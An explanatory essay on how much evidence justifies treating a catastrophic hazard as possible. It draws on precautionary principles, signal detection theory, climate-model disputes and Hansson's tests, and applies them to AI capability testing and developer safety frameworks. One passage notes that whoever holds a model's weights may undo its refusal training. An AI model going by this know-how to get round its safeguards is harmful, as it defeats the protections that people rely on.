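# Evidential thresholds for treating a catastrophic hazard as possible

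## What does it mean to treat a catastrophic hazard as possible?

A catastrophic hazard is a source of harm that could kill many people or do damage on a comparable scale. People who manage such hazards often have to decide what to do before anyone has shown that the harm can happen. They have only a "might" claim, which is a claim that a hazard may exist, or that a harm may occur, without proof that it does or will. An evidential threshold is the kind or amount of evidence at which they must treat the hazard as possible and act on it. Regulators and industry have argued for decades over where that threshold should lie for chemicals, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same argument about their own products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls the policymaker's version of this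 problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

*Hazard*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, property damage or social and economic disruption. This includes dam failures and factory explosions as well as earthquakes and epidemics. A hazard need not be harming anyone. PreventionWeb, a UN website about disasters, describes disaster risk as the product of the hazard, the exposure of people and property to it, and their vulnerability. An old dam above an empty valley is as much a hazard as the same dam above a town, but it poses far less risk.

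The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five meanings of "risk" in wide technical use. The standard one among risk analysts is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity, which is often measured in deaths. For a hazard that nobody has shown to exist, there may be no useful estimate of that probability. Decision theorists speak of "uncertainty" when people know the possible outcomes but have only rough probabilities for them, or none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "ignorance" for cases where people do not even know all the possible outcomes.

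The line between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that probabilities are clearly known only for textbook dice and coins, and that people who decide "under risk" anywhere else have chosen to simplify by treating an estimate as if it were known. That seems reasonable for a machine part with a long service record, but it is much less reasonable for an expert's guess about how often a new kind of part will fail.

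There is also disagreement about whether a danger that turns out to be unreal was ever a risk. In ordinary speech it was not. Someone who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous is uncertain, but runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, takes the opposite view, using the example of the first atomic bomb. Some people at the time were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because people can only base decisions on what they know. For that reason, his usage is better for making decisions. Treating a hazard as possible therefore means planning on the assumption that it may exist, given present evidence, without asserting that it does.

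### Why catastrophes are a special case

Much of what engineers know about safety comes from accidents. Before airbags became common around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies representing people of many builds, including infants and pregnant women. Inflating airbags still injured a considerable number of people, though mostly lightly, and engineers substantially reduced that number by studying real crashes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

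That method is mostly unavailable for a catastrophic hazard, because there is little or no track record from which to work out a frequency. The absence of past events is weak reassurance, since most disasters that could happen have not happened yet, and no one can reasonably wait for the first event to supply the data. Bostrom points out that human attitudes to risk developed through trial and error with recurring disasters, such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. His argument is about human extinction, which allows no second trial, and it is weaker for anything smaller. A country would survive a catastrophic cyberattack and learn from it, but only after suffering the losses that precaution was supposed to prevent.

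Expected values are also less useful for catastrophic hazards than for frequent accidents. Hansson imagines a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Road accidents are so numerous that random variation evens out, so if the estimates are right, making seat belts compulsory will actually save about 100 people a year. He then compares a 0.001 probability of an event that kills 50 people with a 0.1 probability of an event that kills one. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but in a single choice nobody knows which option will kill fewer people, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow the expected value in a case taken alone. Grouping many decisions under one policy reduces this problem, but he thinks some losses, such as a nuclear war, are too large to even out across any group of decisions.

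### The parts of a precautionary rule

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against harms that are still uncertain. One of the most quoted is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a United Nations text of 1992: where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. There are many others. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, start from the philosopher Neil Manson's finding that they all share one structure:

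- a damage condition, which specifies the harm in question;
- an evidence condition (Manson's own term is "knowledge condition"), which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm;
- a remedy, which can be anything from a ban to money for research on alternatives.

Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, write the principle as a template, E & D → R. If the evidence condition (E) and the damage condition (D) both hold, the rule prescribes the remedy (R). Remedies differ in kind as well as in strength. A factory can remove a fire hazard by replacing a flammable material with a nonflammable one, or it can keep the material and install fire extinguishers, which only reduces the risk. Safety engineers prefer removal when possible, because a flammable material kept in the building could still catch fire through some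 unforeseen chain of events.

The Rio text barely specifies the evidence condition. It rules out requiring full certainty but sets no other standard. Turner and Hartzell call the difficulty of setting one the threshold problem. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity counts as a threat, but if a great deal of evidence is required, the rule no longer applies to the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. Carter and Peterson describe the same two failures. One rule calls for action against bicycling because of unsubstantiated claims about trivial harms, and the other has no effect because it requires something close to absolute certainty.

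Somebody therefore has to choose a point in between, and the choice is tied to the other two parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general form from Alan Randall, who writes on risk and precaution. If the evidence for a threat passes level E and the threat is graver than level T, the response should be stronger than level R. All three levels are adjustable. Randall argues that a remedy likely to produce further evidence about the threat can justify a lower E. On that view, a regulator needs less evidence to order a study than to order a ban. Such a condition is called a trigger when a rule-maker fixes it in advance and attaches a required response to it.

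### False alarms and misses

Evidence comes in degrees, but a decision to take precautions is usually yes or no. Any threshold for deciding when the evidence is strong enough will sometimes give the wrong answer, either a false alarm, which leads to precautions against a hazard that is absent, or a miss, which leaves a real hazard without precautions.

The standard analysis is signal detection theory. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* explains it with the example of a radiologist who looks for tumours in scans. Each scan gives the radiologist a stronger or weaker impression that a tumour is present. Tumours give stronger impressions on average, but some healthy scans look worse than some diseased ones, so the two sets of impressions overlap. The radiologist picks a level and says "tumour" whenever the impression exceeds it. A different quantity, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures how well the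 scans separate sick patients from healthy ones. It is the distance between the peaks of the two sets divided by their spread. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, the error rates are as follows.

| d′ | Where the doctor sets the threshold | Tumours missed | Healthy scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High (at the peak for tumours) | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | Halfway between the peaks | 31% | 31% |
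| 1 | Low (at the peak for healthy scans) | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | Halfway between the peaks | 16% | 16% |

With d′ fixed at 1, the doctor can cut misses from 50% to 16% only by letting false alarms rise from 16% to 50%. Lowering the evidential threshold for a catastrophic hazard likewise reduces misses but increases false alarms. As the last row shows, only better information, such as a second kind of scan, reduces both errors together. Heeger's doctor can measure these rates on patients whose biopsies have already settled who was ill. Nobody has a comparable set of catastrophic hazards with known answers, so although the same trade-off applies, the percentages usually can't be measured.

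Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed hazard depends on what people will do with the answer. Scientists mostly guard against false alarms, which they call type I errors or false positives, because a false finding in the textbooks misleads everyone who builds on it. Someone deciding whether a plane with a suspect engine should take off is more concerned about missing a real fault. Hansson concludes that policymakers may act on evidence too weak for the textbooks, provided that scientists still judge its quality.

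Critics of precaution reply that low thresholds will lead to a lot of needless regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that various writers had presented as regulatory false alarms. They accepted only four: the 1976 swine flu campaign in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. In another third the science was still unsettled, and these cases did not count because the definition required at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. Some of them may yet prove to be false alarms. The study undercuts the critics' lists, but it cannot show what share of all precautionary measures were unnecessary, because it started from complaints rather than a sample of regulations. False alarms can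 also do harm. The swine flu campaign caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.

### Possible, likely, and worth acting on

People arguing about catastrophic hazards often conflate three questions: whether the hazard is possible given current knowledge, how likely it is, and what anyone should do about it.

Hansson gives an example in which they differ. He opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is unloaded. Somebody then points it at Hansson's head and asks whether to pull the trigger, and Hansson says no. He has learned nothing new about the gun. A loaded chamber is still barely possible and very unlikely, but the stakes have changed and he loses nothing by refusing.

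People go wrong when they use the answer to one question to answer another. The fact that nobody has shown a hazard can happen does not by itself settle whether to take a cheap precaution. Nor is an event any more likely because it would be terrible. Even the first two questions can have different answers. The philosopher David Resnik, whose version of the precautionary principle asks for reasonable measures against plausible threats, holds that a threat can be scientifically plausible even if we think it almost impossible that it will ever happen.

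### Dangerous capabilities, tests and safety frameworks

A dangerous capability of an AI system is an ability that could lead to grave harm, whether someone uses the system to cause it or the system causes it while acting on its own. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Such an ability is a hazard in the UN's sense, and the risk depends on who can access the model and what protections surround it. Developers train a model on large amounts of data rather than programming its abilities line by line, so they have to find out afterward what it can do. This is why the existence of the hazard can be in doubt.

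The most direct way to test whether a model can help novices make a weapon would be to give it to determined novices and see whether they succeed, but nobody can responsibly run that experiment. Testers mostly use easier stand-ins, such as questions in the relevant science. A model that does badly on these will probably fail at the harder task. Success is more difficult to interpret, because the model may have memorised similar problems from its training data. Failure can also mislead, because the same model may do better with different instructions, further training or extra tools. Testers therefore try to bring out the best performance a system can give, which is called elicitation. Without it, a null result, meaning that testers found no sign of the danger, is weak evidence that the danger is absent.

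A developer's safety framework is a document that ties such results to action. Its main elements are what the Carnegie Endowment primer calls if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. A capability threshold is the level of ability that calls for stronger protections. These fall roughly into measures that stop users from drawing dangerous behaviour out of the model and measures that stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both are needed because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Since the tests are easier than the feared task, a framework can also include a buffer, so that the developer starts responding when results suggest that the capability is near.

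Suppose a company has trained a new AI model that might be able to carry out a very damaging cyberattack without a skilled person directing it. The company's testers have looked for this ability and so far found nothing. The company can release the model with its usual safeguards, or it can add stronger ones, which would require more money and months of delay. Adding the stronger safeguards would be a false alarm if the model lacks the ability, and going without them would be a miss if the model has it. Everyone at the company agrees that the damage would be severe and knows what the remedy would be. They disagree about the evidence condition, which is whether "it might" is enough to justify the stronger safeguards after a run of null results. The answer depends partly on how bad each mistake would be and partly on how likely the tests were to find the ability if it was there.

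## What justifies saying that a catastrophe might happen?

The word "might" covers several different claims. Suppose a scientist says that the sea might rise by a certain amount by 2100. The scientist could mean any of the following:

- The rise is logically possible, so its description contains no contradiction. Even a rise of five kilometres passes this test, although all the ice in the world would not supply nearly enough water.
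- The rise is consistent with what people know. This excludes five kilometres, but it lets in a great deal on subjects about which people know very little.
- Somebody has shown that the rise is possible, by arguing for it from established knowledge.
- The rise is likely enough to matter for some decision. Someone building a nuclear power station on the coast should care about much less likely rises than someone building a beach hut.

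Logical possibility is too weak a standard to guide decisions, because almost any imagined disaster meets it. Likelihood requires a probability, which is often unavailable for a catastrophic hazard. Most of the philosophical argument is therefore about two other standards, that the catastrophe is consistent with what we know and that it has been shown to be possible.

### Serious possibility

In 1980 the American philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "serious possibility" for a hypothesis that is consistent with everything a person currently treats as settled. A hypothesis is serious in this sense if the person knows nothing that would justify ignoring it when deciding what to do, even if it is neither alarming nor well supported.

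A catastrophe is either seriously possible or not, depending on what a person knows at the time. Only then do probabilities come in, to compare the hypotheses that the person's knowledge hasn't ruled out, so a catastrophe can be seriously possible and also extremely unlikely. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere, although we now know that it couldn't have.

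Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) argues that people can judge what could really happen only by relying on what they know. To call an event really possible is to say that it is consistent with present knowledge and that this knowledge already includes everything relevant.

Levi's definition has the awkward consequence that people have to treat more things as seriously possible when they know less. Someone who knows no chemistry, for example, has to treat it as seriously possible that any two liquids under the kitchen sink will explode when mixed.

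### Betz's dilemma

In *What's the worst case?* (2010), Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, starts from the fact that nobody can forecast some systems, such as the global climate, with reliable probabilities. For those systems, forecasters can at most list the possible outcomes, including the worst one, so they need a rule for what goes on the list.

The climate scientist Judith Curry (2010) summarises two obvious rules on her blog. Under "modal inductivism", an outcome counts as possible only if someone can infer it from background knowledge, so the burden of proof falls on whoever says that it is possible. Under "modal falsificationism", people can invent outcomes freely and then rule out those that contradict background knowledge, so the burden falls on whoever denies that an outcome is possible.

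Inductivism leaves out real dangers. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) based its range of future sea levels entirely on climate model simulations, although scientists knew at the time that the models did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, calls this mistake the "verificationist fallacy", which means treating anything nobody has shown to be possible as impossible. He also argues that building scenarios this way violates the precautionary principle. Curry, who says she is "no fan" of that principle, found the argument valid.

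Falsificationism has the opposite problem. On a poorly understood subject, people can invent harmful outcomes much faster than scientists can refute them, and many of those outcomes could not really happen. A policymaker who has to prepare for all of them can't set priorities. Betz at first considered this the lesser problem. *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009) presents falsificationism as the sounder method, though the paper's subtitle also mentions "its limitations".

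His later answer is to stop using a single label. Forecasters should sort hypotheses into three groups:

- verified possibilities, which somebody has shown to be consistent with background knowledge;
- refuted hypotheses, which somebody has shown to be inconsistent with it;
- hypotheses that somebody has stated but nobody has either verified or refuted.

Verifying a possibility means showing that the hypothesis is consistent with what people know, so a verified hypothesis may still be false. Refuting a hypothesis shows that it is false, given what people know. An unresolved hypothesis is either consistent with present knowledge or not, but nobody has yet found out which.

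I think of the 2001 report as the clearest illustration.

The IPCC could have reported the simulated range as verified and larger rises from melting ice sheets as unresolved. This would have avoided the dilemma, because the forecasters would have left nothing out and presented no inventions as findings.

Betz's scheme does not settle how to act on unresolved hypotheses. When probabilities are unavailable, a common rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under the scheme, that outcome could be either the worst verified one or the worst unrefuted one, and the rule does not specify which to use. Betz accepts that his scheme calls standard decision rules into question. The scheme also covers only hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so refuting every known route to a disaster does not show that the disaster is impossible.

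### How much it takes to show that something is possible

Betz sets a strict standard for verification, and he doubts that even the best climate models meet it. All of them contain assumptions that scientists know to be false, and a false assumption can lead to an impossible result. For example, a physics model without friction implies that a ball rolling across a carpet will never stop, but that is no reason to think this might happen.

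The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks this bar is too high. His paper *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023) tests rival definitions of "possible" against a dispute about Antarctica. Floating ice shelves there hold back ice that rests on land. If warming removes the shelves, it will expose tall ice cliffs, which may collapse and expose further cliffs behind them. In 2016 the climate scientists DeConto and Pollard simulated this process and concluded that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. Earlier estimates that left out cliff collapse had gone no higher than 0.45 metres.

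DeConto and Pollard assumed that ice cliffs taller than about 90 metres collapse. In 2019 Clerc and colleagues pointed out that this figure came from studies of cliffs that were already exposed. How a newly exposed cliff behaves depends on how quickly it loses its ice shelf, and the break-up of the Larsen B shelf suggested that this loss takes days to weeks. In the model Clerc and colleagues used, only cliffs taller than about 540 metres would collapse at that speed. Reviews in 2020 still described cliff collapse as controversial, and that year a group that included DeConto and Pollard could neither confirm nor exclude it as a main cause of ice loss.

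Katzav defines a claim as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the basic way its subject works, meaning the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms. To establish a possibility, someone therefore has to show that something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring the event about. This dispute would make little sense under a weaker definition that counted anything not ruled out as possible. Everyone agreed in 2016 that nobody had ruled out a one-metre contribution, so DeConto and Pollard would have had nothing to prove. Nobody could ever establish a possibility if it had to be consistent with everything we know, because computers are not powerful enough to include all the known interactions between ice, ocean and atmosphere.

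The case study shows how climate scientists use a word, but not how risk managers should use it. Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* adds a practical argument against taking seriously every idea that people can't rule out. They would have too many ideas to reason about, and most would be about nothing real. For example, a six-year-old may be unable to rule out that the six-year-old next door has hacked her offline computer game and improves its graphics whenever the family is asleep.

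This is a good reason not to treat all unrefuted hypotheses alike, but a weaker reason to ignore them. On Katzav's account, it is at least unclear whether anyone should act on a hypothesis that falls short of full possibility. Ice-cliff collapse is currently such a hypothesis, so the account offers little guidance to someone planning a sea wall. The two accounts work better together, because Katzav's test is a workable standard for calling a possibility verified, and hypotheses that fail it remain under consideration in Betz's unresolved group.

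### Should scientists give probabilities instead?

Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects to the view that climate models show only what might happen. All scientific models contain false assumptions, and a false assumption does not by itself make a model's results mere possibilities. Astronomers, for example, get planetary velocities right with models that treat planets as points. Climate models from as far back as the 1970s predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature well. Scientists also rely on such models to work out how much of past warming people caused, and a consistent possibilist would have to say only that people might have caused it.

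Dethier's most important objection for catastrophic hazards is that someone who counts only model results as possible will probably miss the extremes. If models were a random sample, it would take fourteen of them to have even a 50% chance of including one result from the most extreme 5%. A probability distribution, by contrast, at least gives extreme results some probability.

Katzav replies that he was arguing that scientists usually can't tell what a model's past successes imply about its uncertain predictions, not that false assumptions make a model useless. Around 2010, models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a large system of ocean currents, only with about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates for past collapses. Nobody could work out how this error affected predictions for the present century, and the models' good record on average temperature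 did not help.

He also argues that giving two hazards the same low probability, say 1%, would hide a difference in how well they are understood. A supervolcanic eruption this century has a low probability because such eruptions are known to be rare, whereas scientists do not yet know whether rapid ice-cliff collapse can contribute much to sea levels by 2100.

Dethier seems right about average temperatures, where model results can be checked against a record, but Katzav's argument is stronger for catastrophic extremes, where the tail of a distribution mostly reflects the assumptions behind it. Katzav also agrees that model results alone are not enough, and would add evidence about processes that the models leave out. The IPCC did something similar in 2013. It estimated a likely sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 under high emissions, and used separate evidence about unstable ice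 sheets to consider a possible further rise of a few tenths of a metre.

Katzav attributes a different criticism to Frame and colleagues (2007) and Frigg and colleagues (2015), that possibilists need to specify which model results count as possibilities worth taking seriously. Betz's and Katzav's definitions address this demand, but they lead to different conclusions about the same models.

Other researchers have tried to put numbers on possibility. In possibility theory, each hypothesis gets a value from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and the value for "A or B" is the larger of the two: Π(A ∪ B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)). Possibilities therefore don't add up the way probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes do. If twenty models with the same flaw all predict an outcome, it is no more possible than if one does. In 2017 Le Cozannet and colleagues gave a value of 1 to the IPCC's likely range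 of sea-level rise, and values of 0.34 or less to rises above that range, up to maximums of 1.5, 2 or 5 metres from the literature. They derived 0.34 from the IPCC's judgement that the likely range had a probability of at least 66%. Katzav objects that this reintroduces the doubtful probabilities, and that no planner could ignore something with a probability of up to 34%.

The scale that Curry proposed in 2019 has a similar problem with its labels. On this scale, an outcome is "borderline impossible" if experts seriously disagree about whether it is possible. Curry says that the scale does not map directly to probabilities, but a reader could easily take that label to mean that experts think the outcome almost certainly won't happen.

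### Kinds of support for a claim about AI

The same distinctions apply to "might" claims about AI, such as the earlier claim that a new model might be able to carry out a very damaging cyberattack unaided. The table ranks the kinds of support such a claim can have, from weakest to strongest, with invented examples.

| Kind of support | Example | What it justifies saying |
|---|---|---|
| A story without a mechanism | An AI system somehow shuts down the power grid | Nobody has ruled this out |
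| A described causal path | An analyst lists the steps of an attack and explains how a model could perform each one | The attack could happen this way if every step works, and testers know which abilities to look for |
| An extrapolated trend | Each new model completes more of a practice attack than the last | A model may have the ability by about a certain date if the trend continues |
| A related ability already observed | This model finds unknown flaws in ordinary software | The model has part of what the attack requires |
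| A demonstration under artificial conditions | The model takes over a simulated grid network with weak security and no defenders | The model can carry out the attack under those conditions |
| A demonstration under realistic conditions | The model takes over an accurate replica of a grid operator's network while professionals defend it | The model very probably has the ability, and the main uncertainty is whether anyone will use it |

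A catastrophe scenario without a mechanism belongs at best in Betz's unresolved group. It can justify spending a few hours looking for a mechanism, but demanding a ban because of it is a mere possibility argument, which rests only on what an action could lead to. A causal path can meet Katzav's standard if every step relies on something people already understand, but often one step is a guess, as the collapse height was for the ice cliffs.

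The order is only a rough guide. A trend ranks above a causal path because it includes measurements of real systems, but a trend based on three models is weaker than a path in which only one small step is uncertain. Different kinds of support also add up. A trend is much more convincing if someone can explain what is driving it and why that will continue.

The meaning of "could" changes further down the table. Betz points out that people use the same words for what is consistent with their knowledge and for what someone is able to do. For all anyone knows, the number of sun-like stars in the galaxy is even, but nobody can make it even. "The model could shut down a power grid" can also be read both ways. If the only support is a story or a causal path, it means that shutting one down is consistent with what people know about the model, but after a realistic demonstration it means that the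 model is able to do it.

Artificial demonstrations raise Betz's problem about false assumptions again, and Dethier's reply about planets is useful here. An artificial feature matters only if it affects the result. Inventing a name for the simulated grid operator makes no difference, but a demonstration in which nobody defends the operator's network may show very little about a real attack.

### Evidence for one claim, used for another

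Sceptics often object that people present evidence for one claim as evidence for a more alarming one. For example, testers show that a model can break into an undefended network, and journalists report that it can shut down the grid. Evidence does get overstated in this way, in energy research as well as AI. One study of 162 energy scenarios concluded that some renewable sources were "more likely" than others to play an important role, but a count of scenarios is not a probability. In 2011 the conservation group WWF used a scenario to argue that a fully renewable energy supply was "achievable". As Betz notes, a scenario shows at most that something is possible, and it may depend on favourable conditions that nobody can bring about.

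This objection is a reason to rank evidence only against a stated claim. A realistic demonstration that a model can break into office networks is very strong evidence about office networks. For the claim about power grids, it is only evidence of a related ability, which is two rows higher in the table. People who cite it for the larger claim therefore have to argue for the connection, for instance by showing that grid operators use similar software. Clerc and colleagues asked whether it mattered that the 90-metre figure came from a different kind of cliff, and found that it probably did.

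The same mistake can make people too confident that a system is safe. A model's failure to break into one simulated network doesn't by itself show that the model can't attack a power grid.

Sceptics ask for too much if they accept only evidence about the exact catastrophe in question. Nobody can responsibly test for that catastrophe directly, so this standard would leave out a danger because the available tests did not cover it, which was the IPCC's mistake in 2001.

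## When is a bare possibility a reason to act?

Even a well-supported claim that a catastrophe might happen does not settle what to do about it. In debates about new technology, opponents often say it could lead to disaster, enthusiasts say it could solve one of humanity's great problems, and each side treats the possibility as enough to decide the matter. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument. He was writing about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, when nobody knew whether most of the devices people feared or hoped for would ever be feasible.

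The argument has two forms:

- Negative: A can lead to B, and B should not happen, so nobody should do A.
- Positive: A can lead to B, and B should happen, so somebody should do A.

If A is the development of nanotechnology, B could be a new means of mind control in the negative form and a device that clears blocked arteries in the positive form.

### The pistol and the nanodevice

Hansson accepts some of these arguments. One of his examples resembles the checked revolver. A visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe it is, but he should still put it down.

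In a contrasting example, someone argues that research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to the organ that needs them should stop, because the devices might have severe toxic effects that nobody discovers until years later. This argument is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

A bare possibility of harm is a good reason to act when the precaution is very easy to take and puts nothing comparable at risk. Few decisions about catastrophic hazards meet those conditions. A visitor holding a pistol straight off the production line loses nothing by putting it down in case it is loaded. A new drug device is probably more likely to be toxic than the pistol is to be loaded, but stopping the research could lead to deaths.

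There is no limit to how many arguments people can make from bare possibilities. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) gives the example of a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark. Building it might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might not building it. Nobody can act on every such possibility. People tend to consider only those that somebody has already raised, or to pick those that support what they already believe.

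### Hansson's two tests

Hansson proposes two tests to counter these habits. Both involve looking for a rival possibility that would defeat the original argument.

The test of alternative effects concerns what else the same action could cause. A negative argument, which opposes action A because it might cause B, fails if A could also have a good effect that is no less plausible than B and at least as urgent to achieve as B is to avoid. A positive argument, which supports A because it might have a good effect, fails if A could also have an equally plausible and weighty bad effect. "No less plausible" includes cases in which nobody can tell which effect is more plausible, so the test does not require probabilities.

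Nanotechnology might lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour, but it might also lead to implants that let disabled people move and feel again. A more difficult case is flying robots the size of insects. Armies could use them for attacks, but also to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely if each side knows what the other is doing. A critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter could answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't decide who is right, but the exchange is useful because it brings out assumptions on both sides, such as that better intelligence prevents wars.

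Under the test of alternative causes, an argument against an action fails if an equally bad outcome is no less plausible without the action. Some critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. Hansson points out that almost any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever would be funded in place of nanotechnology. The test also applies to arguments in favor of an action. Nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology, and without a credible outline of how either would do it, this is at most an argument for research in general.

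Defeating a mere possibility argument usually does not prove the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone argues that a technology could cause a disaster, but an opposite possibility is equally plausible and equally important. The argument then no longer supports its conclusion, but it does not follow that the technology is safe.

### Dangers that nobody has thought of

Both tests start from a harm that somebody has identified. Hansson argues that it can also be reasonable to worry about effects that nobody has thought of. Suppose someone wants to release a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better and will eventually replace the common one. Even if scientists have dealt with every specific concern, it would not be irrational to refuse to allow the release because of effects they may have missed.

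Heeding every bare possibility of catastrophe would stop useful research. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might spread until it had replaced all the natural water on Earth. Scientists soon found that polywater did not exist. If they had obeyed the warning, they would not have tried to repeat the original experiments, and we might still not know this.

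Hansson offers four informal criteria for deciding when unknown dangers deserve attention:

- Acting involves more uncertainty than not acting. This is necessary but not sufficient.
- The activity is new, since unknown dangers come mainly from untested things.
- Its effects have no known limit in space or time.
- It interferes with a complex system in balance, such as an ecosystem or the atmosphere, which people may be unable to restore.

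The earthworm meets all four criteria, and the bridge does not meet the first. But polywater, as people imagined it, also met all four. We can therefore use the criteria to decide which worries deserve attention, but not which are true. Meeting them is a better reason to experiment carefully than to ban experiments.

### Manson's catastrophe principle

Neil Manson considered a general rule based on mere possibility, the "catastrophe principle", which requires people to take precautions against an activity whenever it could, for all anyone knows, have a catastrophic effect. This rule has the weakest possible evidence condition. As Turner and Hartzell explain, Manson rejects it because the precaution could also, for all anyone knows, lead to a catastrophe.

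Manson's example is the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Unchecked emissions might ruin the planet, but deep cuts might cause a global depression, bring militarist governments to power and end in nuclear war. The principle therefore both requires and forbids the cuts. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, suggests that people overlook this because they apply the principle to the activity that worries them and not to the precaution.

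Manson compares the problem to an objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics replied that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero gives infinity, so the size of the chance makes no difference. The philosopher Alan Hájek noted that, on this reasoning, even going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value, since the diner might end up believing in God anyway.

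Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, replies that the comparison with Pascal's wager fails because the loss from a real catastrophe, even human extinction, is enormous but finite, so probabilities still matter. If a billion lives are at stake, a chance of one in a thousand means a million expected deaths, while one in a million means a thousand. High emissions and emissions cuts could both lead to disaster, but high emissions are much more likely to do so, since scientists have a well-developed theory of how greenhouse gases cause harm.

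This argument is convincing about the climate, but it does not defend the catastrophe principle, since the reason to act is no longer a bare possibility. It is also weaker when nobody has identified a mechanism. For example, television broadcasts might attract aliens, who might either destroy the Earth or save it, and the two chances are unlikely to cancel out exactly. Rendall is reluctant to dismiss even this case. But we would be guessing which chance is larger, and the number of lives at stake doesn't make that guess more reliable.

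Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, avoids the contradiction by comparing options and choosing the one whose worst outcome is least bad. He limits this rule to cases that meet four conditions:

- probabilities are unknown or unreliable;
- the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic.

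Clarke objects that the second condition excludes many disputes in which people appeal to precaution. Opponents of genetically modified crops, for example, care a great deal about feeding the world but doubt the crops will do it. Gardiner also admits that he has no principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. This is a serious gap, because without a requirement that outcomes be realistic, the nuclear war in Manson's example would count against cutting emissions.

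John Weckert and Jim Moor, who write on the ethics of technology, rely instead on the idea that a duty not to cause harm is usually stronger than a duty to do good. This idea could settle a choice between causing harm and forgoing a benefit, but Clarke points out that it does not help when both options might cause harm, as in the Kyoto case.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a broader reply to critics of precaution, which is that they wrongly assume acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. Past cases of regulation suggest that they usually aren't. This is a good general defence of precaution, but someone still has to show which danger is greater in a particular case.

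### Might advanced AI cause a catastrophe, or prevent one?

Suppose someone argues against developing advanced AI because it might cause a catastrophe, without saying how. It might also prevent one, for instance by stopping a pandemic. With so little detail, nobody can say which is more plausible, and preventing a catastrophe matters about as much as not causing one of the same size. The argument therefore fails the test of alternative effects. An argument for developing advanced AI because it might prevent a catastrophe fails for the same reason.

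Both arguments also fail the test of alternative causes. Even without advanced AI, a war or a pandemic might cause a catastrophe, and better vaccines or a treaty might prevent one.

Hansson's criteria for unknown dangers give some support to caution. Advanced AI is new, developers can release it worldwide almost at once, and it could disrupt economies, which Hansson tentatively counts as complex systems. But not acting is less safe here than in the earthworm case, because the common earthworm does its job well enough, while a world without advanced AI still has pandemics and nuclear weapons. The criteria therefore support a ban less than they support looking hard for unknown dangers and introducing AI gradually.

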